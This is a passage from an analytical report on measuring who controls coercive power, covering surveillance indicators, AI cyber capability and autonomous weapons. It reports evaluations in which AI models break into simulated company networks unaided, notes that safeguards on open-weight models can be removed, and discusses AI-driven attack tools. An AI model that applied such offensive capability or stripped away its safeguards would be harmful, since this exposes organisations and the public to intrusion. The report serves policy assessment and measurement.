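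The most interesting result for concentration is that police agencies that had bought more facial recognition later hired fewer officers and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is rare statistical support for the idea that AI reduces the number of people a government needs for coercion. The support is only partial, because a government that hires fewer people may still need as many to agree to carry out the coercion, and the new desk staff may be the people who can search the system.

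Security contracts also helped the companies that won them. Two years after its first contract from a police agency in a prefecture with above-median unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 per cent, and its likelihood of starting to export had tripled. Repression at home may therefore contribute to exports. However, the study took many of its export deals from the bibliography of Feldstein's 2019 report, so the study and Feldstein's index are not independent evidence about where Chinese systems go.

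Contracts show what the police bought but not who may use it. The main analysis also leaves out purchases by provincial and central government. In Xinjiang, where China has used surveillance most intensively against a whole population, almost 40 per cent of security contracts were made at the provincial level, so the study is least informative about the most centralised case. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

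### Indicators of who can watch whom

Better measures would follow the data past the camera. The five below are proposals, and each can mislead if used alone.

The **share of the population covered by linked records** is the percentage of residents whose files from several databases an official can retrieve with one search. This share is hard to estimate from the size of each database alone. If five databases each cover 80 per cent of the population, the share of residents who appear in all five could be anything from zero to 80 per cent, and would be 33 per cent if gaps in one database were unrelated to gaps in the others. The measure also needs an error rate, because a resident whose file includes someone else's debts should not count as covered.

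An example with invented figures shows why the cost of surveillance matters for control as well as for scale. Having six officers at a time follow one person around the clock for a year takes 52,560 officer-hours, or about 29 full-time officers working 1,800 hours each. At $60,000 per officer, that costs $1.75 million. If software instead tracks the person's phone, car and face, with $500 in computing costs and an analyst reading its summary for an hour a week, the total is about $2,200. A $17.5 million budget that once covered ten people would now cover almost 8,000. The number of people who need to know the target's identity also falls from 29, any of whom might have warned a newspaper, to one analyst.

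This figure covers the cost of adding one more target but not the cost of building the network, and both are worth reporting. Feldstein mentions that Pakistan bought a system from the Canadian company Sandvine to monitor internet traffic for $18.5 million, or less than ten cents per inhabitant. Surveillance that costs little per person may also be rather poor. The $2,200 system loses anyone who leaves their phone at home and covers their face, while the six officers might still be able to follow that person.

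**The number of agencies and people able to search the whole system** is one measure of control, but a low number isn't always reassuring. If 12 people can each search alone, a tiny group controls the system, while giving 2,000 people that access disperses the capability but leaves residents with more people to fear. If each user had a one per cent chance per year of looking up a rival or a former partner, it would happen about 20 times a year with 2,000 users and probably not at all with 12. In both cases one person is enough to run a search, as with the engineers who could each change a police system alone, so the rule for approving searches matters too.

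One measure is the share of searches that need outside approval, meaning that someone the searching agency can't dismiss, such as a judge, has to agree first. Counting searches can be badly misleading. Suppose the police run 990 searches for a single person, all with a warrant, and ten bulk searches without one, each covering 50,000 people. Approval then covers 99 per cent of the searches but only 0.2 per cent of the people searched. The share of people is the better figure to publish, along with how often the judge refuses.

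A useful measure of dependence on one supplier is how much of the surveillance system would stop, and how soon, if its most important supplier withdrew. A list of suppliers doesn't show this. Feldstein notes that most governments avoid relying on a single company or country, and gives Saudi Arabia as an example. Huawei had contracts to build safe cities there, NEC provided facial-recognition cameras, BAE had supplied interception technology, and Google and Microsoft oversaw cloud servers. A Herfindahl index of these contracts would probably be low, which would suggest little dependence. But if the companies supply different layers of one system and none of them can be replaced, any one of them could stop the system by withdrawing.

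A government that doesn't depend on suppliers has more control over surveillance, but this may harm the people it watches because it removes an outsider who might refuse to help, as Anthropic tried to do over mass surveillance. Suppliers can also fail to protect the data they hold. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed a breach at a contractor that may have exposed 70,000 photographs of users' identity documents.

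### Two cities with the same cameras

Two hypothetical cities each have a million residents and 10,000 cameras. In City A, all the cameras feed a centre in the mayor's office, where software links faces to residents' tax, vehicle and phone records. Any of 12 staff can search the system. In City B, the transport, schools, housing and police departments run 2,500 cameras each and keep separate recordings. Before officers can follow someone across the city, all four department heads and a particular judge must agree. An officer in each department then spends two hours a day going through its footage.

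| Indicator | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Residents with linked records | 90% | 0% |
| Cost of following one resident for a year | About $2,200 | About $97,000 |
| People who can search the whole system alone | 12 | 0 |
| Smallest sufficient group to approve and run a search | 1 | 5 or more |
| Smallest blocking group | 12 | 1 |
| Searches needing outside approval | 0% | 100% |

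A resident who has annoyed the mayor is much safer in City B. The difference may be smaller than it appears in the table if the mayor appoints all four heads of department, since they then count as one decision-maker and only the judge is independent. City B's safeguards also slow urgent searches. It might need a day to collect the signatures to trace a kidnapped child, which City A could do in minutes. City B could let one department search alone in an emergency and have the judge review the search afterwards, but the smallest sufficient group would then fall to one whenever that department declared an emergency. An assessor should therefore ask how many searches used the exception.

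City A's figures also change if the city moves the system to a supplier's cloud. The supplier can then switch the system off, so the smallest blocking group falls from 12 people to one company, which may be in another country. This adds a restraint on the mayor only if the company would be willing to use that power.

The table also can't show how easily City B could switch to City A's arrangement. If its four departments use compatible cameras and file formats, a new mayor might need only a software licence and a change in the rules to link them. Before AI, the work required to combine the records was a safeguard. An assessment of City B should estimate how long the switch would take and identify who could prevent it.

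### Kyrgyzstan and Turkey

Kyrgyzstan shows how quickly a government can centralise access to data. Vesteinsson reports that in July 2025 its government nationalised the telecommunications company ElKat, and a presidential decree required every internet provider to route its international traffic through ElKat. The monopoly began in August and was meant to last a year, but the authorities proposed an extension when the year was up. Under the monopoly, anyone with access to ElKat's network could monitor all the traffic crossing the border, which would previously have required access to every provider that carried some of it.

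ElKat's position mainly helps with collection. The company can more easily see which services someone uses than what they write, because most websites and messaging services encrypt their traffic, and somebody still has to link the traffic to names. The change is still large, but the usual indices would classify it poorly. It fits none of Feldstein's four categories, and Freedom House asks about centralised infrastructure and provider monopolies under obstacles to internet access, not under surveillance.

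A Turkish bill could link social media accounts to government identity records. Parliament passed it in April 2026 to keep children under 15 off social media, but it still awaited final approval at the end of May. Platforms could check ages only through e-Devlet, the government's digital identity portal, so adults would have to identify themselves too. Vesteinsson warns that this would effectively tie every account to a real name, in a country that routinely imprisons people for what they post. At present, police who want to know who runs an anonymous account may have to ask a foreign company, which can refuse. How much that would change depends on the portal's design, since it could in principle confirm someone's age without recording which account the check was for. If it does keep that record, the share of social media users with linked records would rise to nearly 100 per cent, even if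 no cameras were added.

### What fear does to the data

A government with high surveillance coverage can still misread what it sees. In the *Journal of Democracy*, Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI systems trained on data from frightened people learn from distorted signals, which may lead rulers to mistake silence for loyalty. People who know that the state is watching use coded language, wear masks and move from public posts to private chats, so the model learns from behaviour they have already abandoned. Local officials hide trouble when their superiors reward calm and exaggerate threats when they reward vigilance, and vendors overstate how reliable their products are.

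Iran is a possible example. By May 2026, after a shutdown of about 88 days, Iranians could buy "Internet Pro" access to the global internet for five times the normal price if they consented to surveillance. A model trained on data from those subscribers would learn how people behave when they can afford the fee and know they are being watched, which is a poor guide to how everyone else behaves.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that no amount of processing power can remove the trade-off between false alarms and missed threats in mass surveillance. Suppose a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats to the regime. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged is a real threat. Raising the threshold for an alert reduces the false alarms but misses more real threats.

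That is too strong. If a second check is equally accurate and uses independent evidence, it cuts the 10,000 false alarms to about 100 and still catches nearly all ten. AI makes second checks easy to run. But fear makes the checks less independent, because a careful opponent who says nothing on the phone will probably say nothing online either, so both checks miss the same person. Better AI should help a regime find careless opponents more than careful ones. A regime that doesn't mind punishing innocent people may not care about false alarms, although Anastasopoulos and Lian expect such punishment to build up anger.

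They accept that AI works well when the state already knows whom it is looking for. In 2019, the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin, an activist who had staged a solo demonstration, without having to predict anyone's loyalty. The distinction between identifying people and predicting their loyalty helps reconcile their argument with the results from China, where facial recognition seems to have dampened local unrest between 2014 and 2020. Police can use it to identify people who turn up, and the prospect of being identified may keep others at home, even if the software cannot detect what anyone thinks. When protests against Covid lockdowns broke out in many Chinese cities in November 2022, a system tuned to identify individuals struggled to contain them.

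Surveillance coverage should count as a measure of a government's power over people it can already name, such as journalists, judges and opposition candidates. It should count for much less as a measure of the power to predict who will rebel, though how much less is hard to estimate from outside. A government could check how many past protests its system predicted, but the officials who keep that record may have reasons to falsify it.

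## Measuring control over cyber operations

Cyber operations involve breaking into other people's computers to steal data, alter it or stop systems from working. Most rely on a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or in how it is set up, and an exploit, which is a way of using that flaw. Once the software's maker repairs the flaw, the exploit works only on machines whose owners haven't installed the update. Unlike a camera network, which keeps most of its value from one year to the next, a tool for breaking into computers can therefore become useless in a day.

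Governments keep their exploits secret, so outsiders can't count them. A count would be hard to interpret anyway. Suppose one agency has 20 exploits for 20 different flaws, and another has 20 exploits for the same flaw. A single update can disable all of the second agency's exploits but only one of the first agency's. Two agencies may also rely on the same flaw without knowing it. If defenders catch one of them using it and fix it, neither agency can use it again, whereas one country firing a missile doesn't remove missiles from another country's arsenal.

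Even an accurate count would leave out the targets' defences, on which the effect of any exploit depends.

### What the national indices measure

The best-known ranking of countries by cyber power is from Harvard's Belfer Center. *National Cyber Power Index 2020* (Voo, Hemani and colleagues, 2020) set out the original method. The index ranked 30 countries using 32 indicators of intent and 27 of capability, grouped under seven objectives: surveillance, defence, offence, intelligence, control of information, commercial growth and the setting of international norms. *Can Offensive Cyber and Information Control Capabilities Be Simultaneously Measured* (The Diplomat, 2020) describes the index's inputs.

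This established composite index measures something much broader than coercive capability. A country can climb the ranking by building up its technology industry or by being active in diplomacy, neither of which helps it break into computer systems. The index also counts intent, so a government that quietly built a large hacking force and published no strategy would probably score too low.

The Belfer Center's *National Cyber Power Index 2022* (2022) draws only on public sources, and warns that a country may fall in the ranking even if its power has not declined. It also leaves out non-state actors. AI has made this omission more serious, because companies developed the models that now perform best in hacking tests.

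The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London, uses a narrower measure. According to *Military Cyber Capabilities*, it mainly covers active-duty military units responsible for cyber operations, along with some reservists. The IISS acknowledges that a full assessment of national cyber power would have to include civilian capacities, and that it relies on a few indicators because information is scarce. Its results are easier to interpret than Belfer's because they cover identifiable units under military command, but they would leave out a civilian intelligence agency even if it did most of a country's hacking.

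AI makes the size of a cyber unit a worse guide to its strength. If software takes over the work of 50 operators and the unit then shrinks by 30 people, it may be stronger than before. Neither index would change if a government or company gained access to a much better model.

### Access and the gap in months

One alternative is to measure who can use the most capable models. There are four levels of access. A developer's own staff use internal models before anyone else. Only organisations the developer approves can use restricted models. Anyone with an account can use a public model, usually with safeguards that block requests to attack computers. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

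The gap between two levels is the time from when a model at the more exclusive level first reaches some standard to when a model at the less exclusive level matches it. Using this gap to measure concentration is only a proposal, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, already estimates one such gap.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. On 70 short tasks that each tested a particular skill, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a longer simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The gap is four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January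 and September 2025. AISI treats the simulated attack as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, put the gap at four to six months in December 2026. He expected open models to match the hacking ability of OpenAI's Astra models during 2027.

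Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, fits these estimates. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found it well below the newest closed models. On a harder set of tests, described in the security company Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, no publicly evaluated model had solved anything by the end of 2025. Closed models had their first successes early in 2026, and Kimi K3 has since done the same. However, Irregular found that the best closed models were still much more reliable over long operations.

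Publishing a model doesn't give everyone equal use of it. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, just holding it in memory would take 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A criminal group could rent that many chips, but someone with only a gaming computer could not run the model at home.

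The gap in capability can also widen while the gap in months shrinks, if progress speeds up. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of the longest tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to every 4.7 months.

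Suppose open models trail the leaders by eight months, the middle of the older range, and the length of tasks the leaders can do doubles every eight months. The leaders can then do tasks twice as long as open models can. If the delay falls to 5.5 months, the middle of the newer range, but the doubling time falls to 4.7 months, the leaders can do tasks about 2.25 times as long (2^(5.5/4.7)). Their lead in task length has grown slightly even though the delay has shrunk by almost a third. This rough illustration shows why an assessment should report the difference in performance along with the number of months.

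The gap between restricted and public models is harder to express in months. In April 2026 AISI reported on Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's public GPT-5.5. The restricted model did better, but not by a wide margin. In the simulated attack on a company network, a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

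Later in the year, the two levels began to share the same model. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, on the independent website mythos.one, Anthropic describes the public Claude Fable 5.1 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with different safeguards. The gap in months is then zero. The difference in access depends on how well the public version's safeguards resist attempts to get round them, which an assessor would need to test separately.

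Outsiders know least about internal models. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest cyber rating in its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches that rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The announcement gave outsiders some warning, but they can't calculate the gap unless developers publish the date an internal model first passed a standard test.

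### Who received the restricted models

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it offered access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding flaws in important software before attackers do. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access to the model. Partners were to use it for defensive work, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry.

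Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early June. Anthropic then expanded the programme from about 50 organisations to about 200, and required the new organisations to meet its security conditions.

Access then stopped widening. The successor, Mythos 5, went to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic withdrew it in June under the American export-control order and restored it to a set of American organisations once the government approved. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page says that Mythos 5.1 was also limited to a small set of vetted organisations. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that OpenAI limited a comparable release, GPT-5.5 Cyber, to security professionals.

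Expanding access from 50 organisations to 200 spread the ability to find flaws much more than it spread control. Anthropic chose every recipient and could withdraw the model from all of them, so the smallest group able to block its use was still one company. No group can block the use of an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded.

A count of organisations with access to a model also leaves out how many people in each can use it. If five engineers at each of 200 organisations can use the model, 1,000 people have access. If 500 at each can, 100,000 people do, and a stolen login or a disloyal employee becomes much more likely.

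### What the most capable models can do

AISI tests whether AI models can carry out whole attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. The attack on it has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in April 2026.

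By December AISI had a much harder test, which its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the network and expected no model released in 2026 to break in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

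The models received an objective and no further help. Under these conditions, the smallest group that can carry out a break-in is one person with access to a model whose safeguards are off. A team of specialists doing the same job would have included several people who could refuse or tell others about it.

Zero Energy was still easier than many real targets. It had automated protection but no staff watching for intruders, and AISI had to turn off one Windows security feature for technical reasons. A mistake in the network's configuration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports Haigh's point that the network may have been more secure than many real ones. Haigh thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British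 company networks unaided, but saw no evidence that they could evade a capable security team.

The absence of human defenders is probably the most important limitation, because Astra seems to have improved less at avoiding detection than at breaking in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's average success rate at finding and exploiting flaws was 100 per cent, against 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At evasion, Astra scored 52 per cent and Sol 51 per cent. Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

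Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Digital signatures let a computer check that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). People contributed little cryptographic expertise and mainly managed the project and verified the computations.

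No system in use was affected, and researchers have broken other candidates during the same standards process, including one in about an hour on a laptop. Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, but *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, judges the two results to be very different in quality. The HAWK discovery was new in how little human expertise it needed.

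HAWK also shows how a capability can appear without changing any index. Anthropic published the weakness. If the scheme had been in wide use and a government had found the weakness first and kept it secret, that government would have gained a powerful means of attack that no ranking based on public sources could include. The discovery cost $100,000, about 600 times as much as a median break-in at Zero Energy. Any national intelligence agency could afford that, but getting access to the model would have been harder.

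### How far ordinary capability has spread

In November 2026 the UK's NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents. The attackers took software that defenders had designed to test their own networks and combined it with cheap open models or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Some attacks broke into systems and others interrupted services.

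The weaknesses were old ones, such as easily guessed passwords and systems that nobody should have connected to the internet. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says that flaws that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes. It adds that the rise in attacks coincided with the appearance of free tools, including Artex and Cairn.

On 5 December the FBI warned that similar campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement around the world since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The American cyber defence agency, CISA, said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI published 102 internet addresses and some identifying traces of Artex to help defenders recognise it (Constantin,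 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*).

Free tools help states as well as small criminal groups, so these warnings do not by themselves show that power is moving from states to those groups. American officials increasingly suspect that hackers affiliated with China used Artex to enter an unclassified CIA system and an FBI database, according to a New York Times story summarised in Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. American agencies have not publicly confirmed this, and China denies it. If the suspicion is right, a free tool let a powerful state keep its own secret exploits in reserve and hide among thousands of other users.

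Counts of attacks are weak evidence about anyone's cyber capability. The NCSC dealt with 89 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2024 and 204 in the following year, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four 'nationally significant' cyber attacks every week*. For the year to August 2026, ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* gives 80, a fall of 61 per cent. Attacks may have become less serious, but the NCSC may also have classified them differently, and victims may have reported fewer of them. The last period also ended just before the rise that the NCSC described in November.

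### Two tiers and a misleading average

In an earlier forecast for the period to 2027, the NCSC expected AI to divide attackers into two tiers. Only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations, while most other groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. The forecast looks broadly right about the lower tier, but the upper tier is larger than forecast because it now includes the companies that develop the models.

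The two tiers can move in opposite directions. Suppose that ten organisations can carry out hard operations, such as breaking into a well-defended ministry, and 100 groups can carry out ordinary ones, such as breaking into a neglected company server. A new model then lets two of the ten organisations get past improved defences that stop the other eight. Meanwhile, free tools raise the number of groups capable of ordinary operations to 10,000. If the organisations in each tier are equally capable, the established measures give these results:

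| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Herfindahl index, hard operations | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Herfindahl index, ordinary operations | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Average of the two Herfindahl indices | 0.055 | 0.25 |
| Effective number, hard operations | 10 | 2 |
| Effective number, ordinary operations | 100 | 10,000 |
| Average of the two effective numbers | 55 | 5,001 |

The average Herfindahl index rises more than fourfold, which suggests that cyber capability has become much more concentrated, but the average effective number rises about ninetyfold, which suggests that it has become much more dispersed. Both averages come from the same facts, and neither would help someone decide what to do. The owner of the neglected server has a hundred times as many possible attackers. The ministry has only two, but if one of them threatens it, it can no longer turn to eight other organisations for a comparable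 capability.

The boundary between the tiers also moves. If open models take about half a year to catch up, an operation that only two organisations can carry out in January may be available to many groups by July. By then the two organisations may have moved on to something harder, so they can stay ahead indefinitely even though their monopoly on any one operation is short.

### Comparing the indicators

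Four indicators together would show more about how concentrated control over cyber operations is than a national ranking does. Security teams already track repair times, but using any of the four to measure concentration is still only a proposal.

| Indicator | Recent figure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with access | About 50, then about 200, for Mythos Preview | Resold or stolen access, and who can withdraw the model |
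| Gap between closed and open-weight models | 4–7 months | The difference in performance during those months |
| Cost per successful operation | $168 for a median run at Zero Energy | Failed attempts and human defenders |
| Time to repair | No comparable public figure; NCSC advises hours, not days | Systems that nobody can repair |

The cost of a run is useful only alongside its success rate. In AISI's comparison, a run of the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro on The Last Ones cost $1.19, against about $85 for an older closed model, but DeepSeek did not get nearly as far. If a model never succeeds, its cost per success can't be calculated, however little each run costs. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at Zero Energy, so its cost per success was close to the cost of a run. If only one attempt in 100 worked against real networks, its cost per success would rise to about $16,800, which many criminal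 groups could still recover from one ransom.

Time to repair determines whether early access helps defenders. Suppose a company uses a restricted model to find 500 flaws in its systems and can repair 50 a month. If attackers get a comparable model after seven months, 150 flaws remain. If they get it after four months, 300 remain. If the company could repair 100 a month, only 100 would remain after four months, fewer than after seven months at the original rate.

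Defenders have some advantages over attackers. They can examine their own systems openly, and a software maker can protect millions of customers by repairing one flaw. According to *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, AI helped to discover two critical flaws in a programming language that 70 per cent of websites depend on, and governments and companies rushed to install updates. But every website's owner had to install them, and an attacker needs only one site that hasn't been updated. Attackers can also learn where to look for a flaw when its repair is announced.

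Whether AI favours attack or defence therefore depends partly on how well an organisation maintains its systems. A large technology company with early access to a restricted model may become safer, while a water utility with machines from the 1990s becomes easier to attack. Extra time to prepare does not protect machines that nobody can update, so the NCSC advises organisations to replace them or take them offline.

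## Measuring control over weapons

Weapons are easier to count than exploits, and analysts have long compared armed forces by their spending, troops and equipment. Spending measures soldiers, ships and software in the same unit, but a state can spend heavily on weapons that no longer work well. Both the Composite Index of National Capability and the effective number of military organisations use troop numbers. Equipment counts usually cover large items such as tanks, aircraft and warships.

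Equipment counts mislead when a cheap weapon defeats an expensive one. Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) cites a Ukrainian military spokesperson who said Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults because the zone in which drones can find and destroy them now reaches 20 kilometres. An inventory would still count those tanks, even if Russia rarely uses them in assaults.

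Troop numbers used to be a rough guide both to a force's strength and to how many people could refuse an order. Autonomous weapons weaken the link between the two, because a few people can direct many of them.

### A drone command of 2,000

Suppose a country has an army of 60,000, a national guard of 30,000 and a new drone command of 2,000. Suppose also that analysts can estimate each organisation's share of usable force, meaning its share of the damage the country could do to an invading army in a month.

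| Organisation | Personnel | Share of personnel | Share of usable force | People per 1% of usable force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 60,000 | 65.2% | 20% | 3,000 |
| Guard | 30,000 | 32.6% | 10% | 3,000 |
| Drone command | 2,000 | 2.2% | 70% | 29 |

The Herfindahl index is about 0.532 by personnel, for an effective number of 1.88. It is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.49 = 0.54 by usable force, for an effective number of 1.85. The results are almost the same because the formula uses only the sizes of the shares, not who holds them. But the largest organisation by personnel has 60,000 members, while the largest by usable force is the drone command, which has 2,000. Each member of the drone command accounts for 105 times as much force as a soldier does.

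The number of people per unit of force, which is only a proposed measure, reflects this change, but its value depends heavily on the task. Drones may do most of the damage to an invading column, but they can't search houses or guard a parliament building for long. For occupying the capital, the shares might be 60, 35 and 5 per cent. The drone command would then look unimportant, even though it might still be able to stop the army from reaching the city. An assessor should therefore estimate separately who can carry out an action and who can prevent it.

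Ukraine is the closest real case. Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем* reports a claim that the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the Ukrainian military, make up 2.5 per cent of its personnel but account for 35 per cent of the enemy targets hit. If so, members of this branch average about 21 times as many hits as members of the other branches.

But the branch does not control all of Ukraine's drones. According to the Ukrainian General Staff figures that Kyiv Independent reports, Russia had 46,230 soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded in September 2026, of whom drones killed or wounded 32,739, or about 71 per cent. UA.News' *Unmanned aerial systems killed more than 20,000 Russian soldiers in November* (2026) gives the branch's own tally for September as 13,468. That is about 29 per cent of the total and 41 per cent of the drone casualties, so drone crews in other units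 probably caused more than half of the latter.

These percentages are rough. All the figures come from one side in a war, and the branch's tally includes non-combat casualties, which the General Staff's may not. Ukrainian units also earn points for verified hits and exchange them for drones and other equipment, so they have a reason to record as many hits as possible. The defence ministry requires video of each hit, which limits exaggeration but may favour drones over artillery, because a drone can film its own target. The branch's tally rose to 20,002 in November, but without a total for that month, it is unclear whether its share also rose.

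### Approving, supervising and giving general orders

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The ICRC warns that people who use them will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), a person activates the weapon, its software identifies a target using cameras, radar or heat sensors, and it fires without anyone reviewing the decision.

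Military writers commonly distinguish three levels of autonomy by the position of the human.

| Level | What the person decides | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each strike ("in the loop") | Whether to hit this target now | No strike |
| Supervising many weapons ("on the loop") | Whether to cancel a strike | The strike goes ahead |
| Setting general orders ("out of the loop") | The area, the period and the kind of target | Strikes continue until the orders expire |

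The American defence department's directive on autonomous weapons, in its 2023 revision, draws similar lines between semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

The level of autonomy affects how many people an attack needs. Suppose 100 drones each find a target every 20 minutes, or 300 targets an hour in total. If an operator takes a minute to judge each strike, approving them all takes five operators. One supervisor could watch all 100 drones but would have only 12 seconds per strike. A commander who orders the drones to destroy any armoured vehicle in a valley until dawn makes one decision, and the drones could still hit 300 targets an hour without further supervision.

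Jamming also affects the levels differently. A drone that needs approval can't strike if the enemy cuts its link to the operator. A supervised drone may strike anyway, with nobody able to cancel, unless its designers made it abort when it loses contact.

A drone called "autonomous" may fly by itself but leave the attack to a person, so the word alone doesn't show which level applies. *Multi-drone control* (2026), by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and software plans routes for a group of drones, which fly there without satellite navigation. The operator takes manual control only for the last few minutes. Ukrainian soldiers have used the system to deliver cargo, and one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month.

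Most drone strikes in Ukraine still seem to need a human operator's approval. *Тотальная война дронов*, the Ukrainian outlet Focus's summary of a Business Insider article, reports that Ukrainian units use more than 70 systems based on AI and computer vision, and that the defence ministry wants such systems on every frontline drone. According to the article, the operator still makes the final decision to strike, although the ministry says it trusts algorithms with tasks up to and including autonomous attacks on targets.

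The ICRC, by contrast, says that autonomous weapons already exist. The accounts are compatible if such weapons exist but few units let them attack unsupervised. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes activists describing roughly this situation, in which armed drones have struck independently in some instances but have not been widely rolled out. An assessor should ask which mode a unit normally uses and who may change it, since moving from approval to supervision may only require changing a setting.

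### How many weapons one person directs

Ukraine is short of soldiers, so it has a strong reason to give each operator more weapons. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit, has one pilot run a raid by five bomber drones. Focus reports that Ark Robotics is developing a system to let thousands of drones and robots work together with minimal human intervention, under an operator who could be thousands of kilometres away.

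The number of weapons per operator is easy to understand but exaggerates how many fewer people are needed. Suppose each bomber needs a pilot and a ground crew of three to load, launch and repair it. Five bombers with five pilots need 20 people. If one pilot flies all five, they need 16. The number of weapons per pilot rises fivefold, but the number of people falls by only a fifth, and the ground crews can still refuse to load the bombs.

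Replacing five bomber pilots with one who controls all five bombers also has two opposite effects on how well refusal checks a commander. One pilot's refusal now grounds all five bombers instead of one, but the commander has to find only one willing replacement. If willing pilots are easy to find, the change helps the commander.

The number of drones in an attack also doesn't show whether one person or program directs them all. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) says that people routinely mislabel large Russian attacks with Shahed drones as swarms. A hundred drones that each follow their own programmed route don't coordinate with one another as a swarm does, and a hundred different people may have programmed them.

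### Command chains, software and loss of contact

Longview Philanthropy expects that if AI replaces more and more military decision-makers, "an ever-shrinking number of humans" will hold control. This could create single points of failure that an enemy might disable or take over, or that an insider with privileged access might misuse. Counting independent command chains is one way to look for these points.

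Suppose the hypothetical country's government splits the drone command into four wings, each with its own commander and 17.5 per cent of the country's usable force. The effective number of commands rises from 1.85 to 5.8. A plotter who wants more than half of the country's usable force now needs at least three commanders instead of one. The gain from any division of the armed forces depends on whether the commanders would resist one another.

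The gain also disappears if the wings share software that one engineer can change. That engineer could reprogram every drone in the country to accept orders from a new source, whatever the four commanders wanted.

| Indicator | One drone command | Four wings, separate software | Four wings, shared software |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per 1% of usable force | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Drones per operator | 50 | 50 | 50 |
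| Independent drone command chains | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Fewest commanders with over half the country's force | 1 | 3 | 3 |
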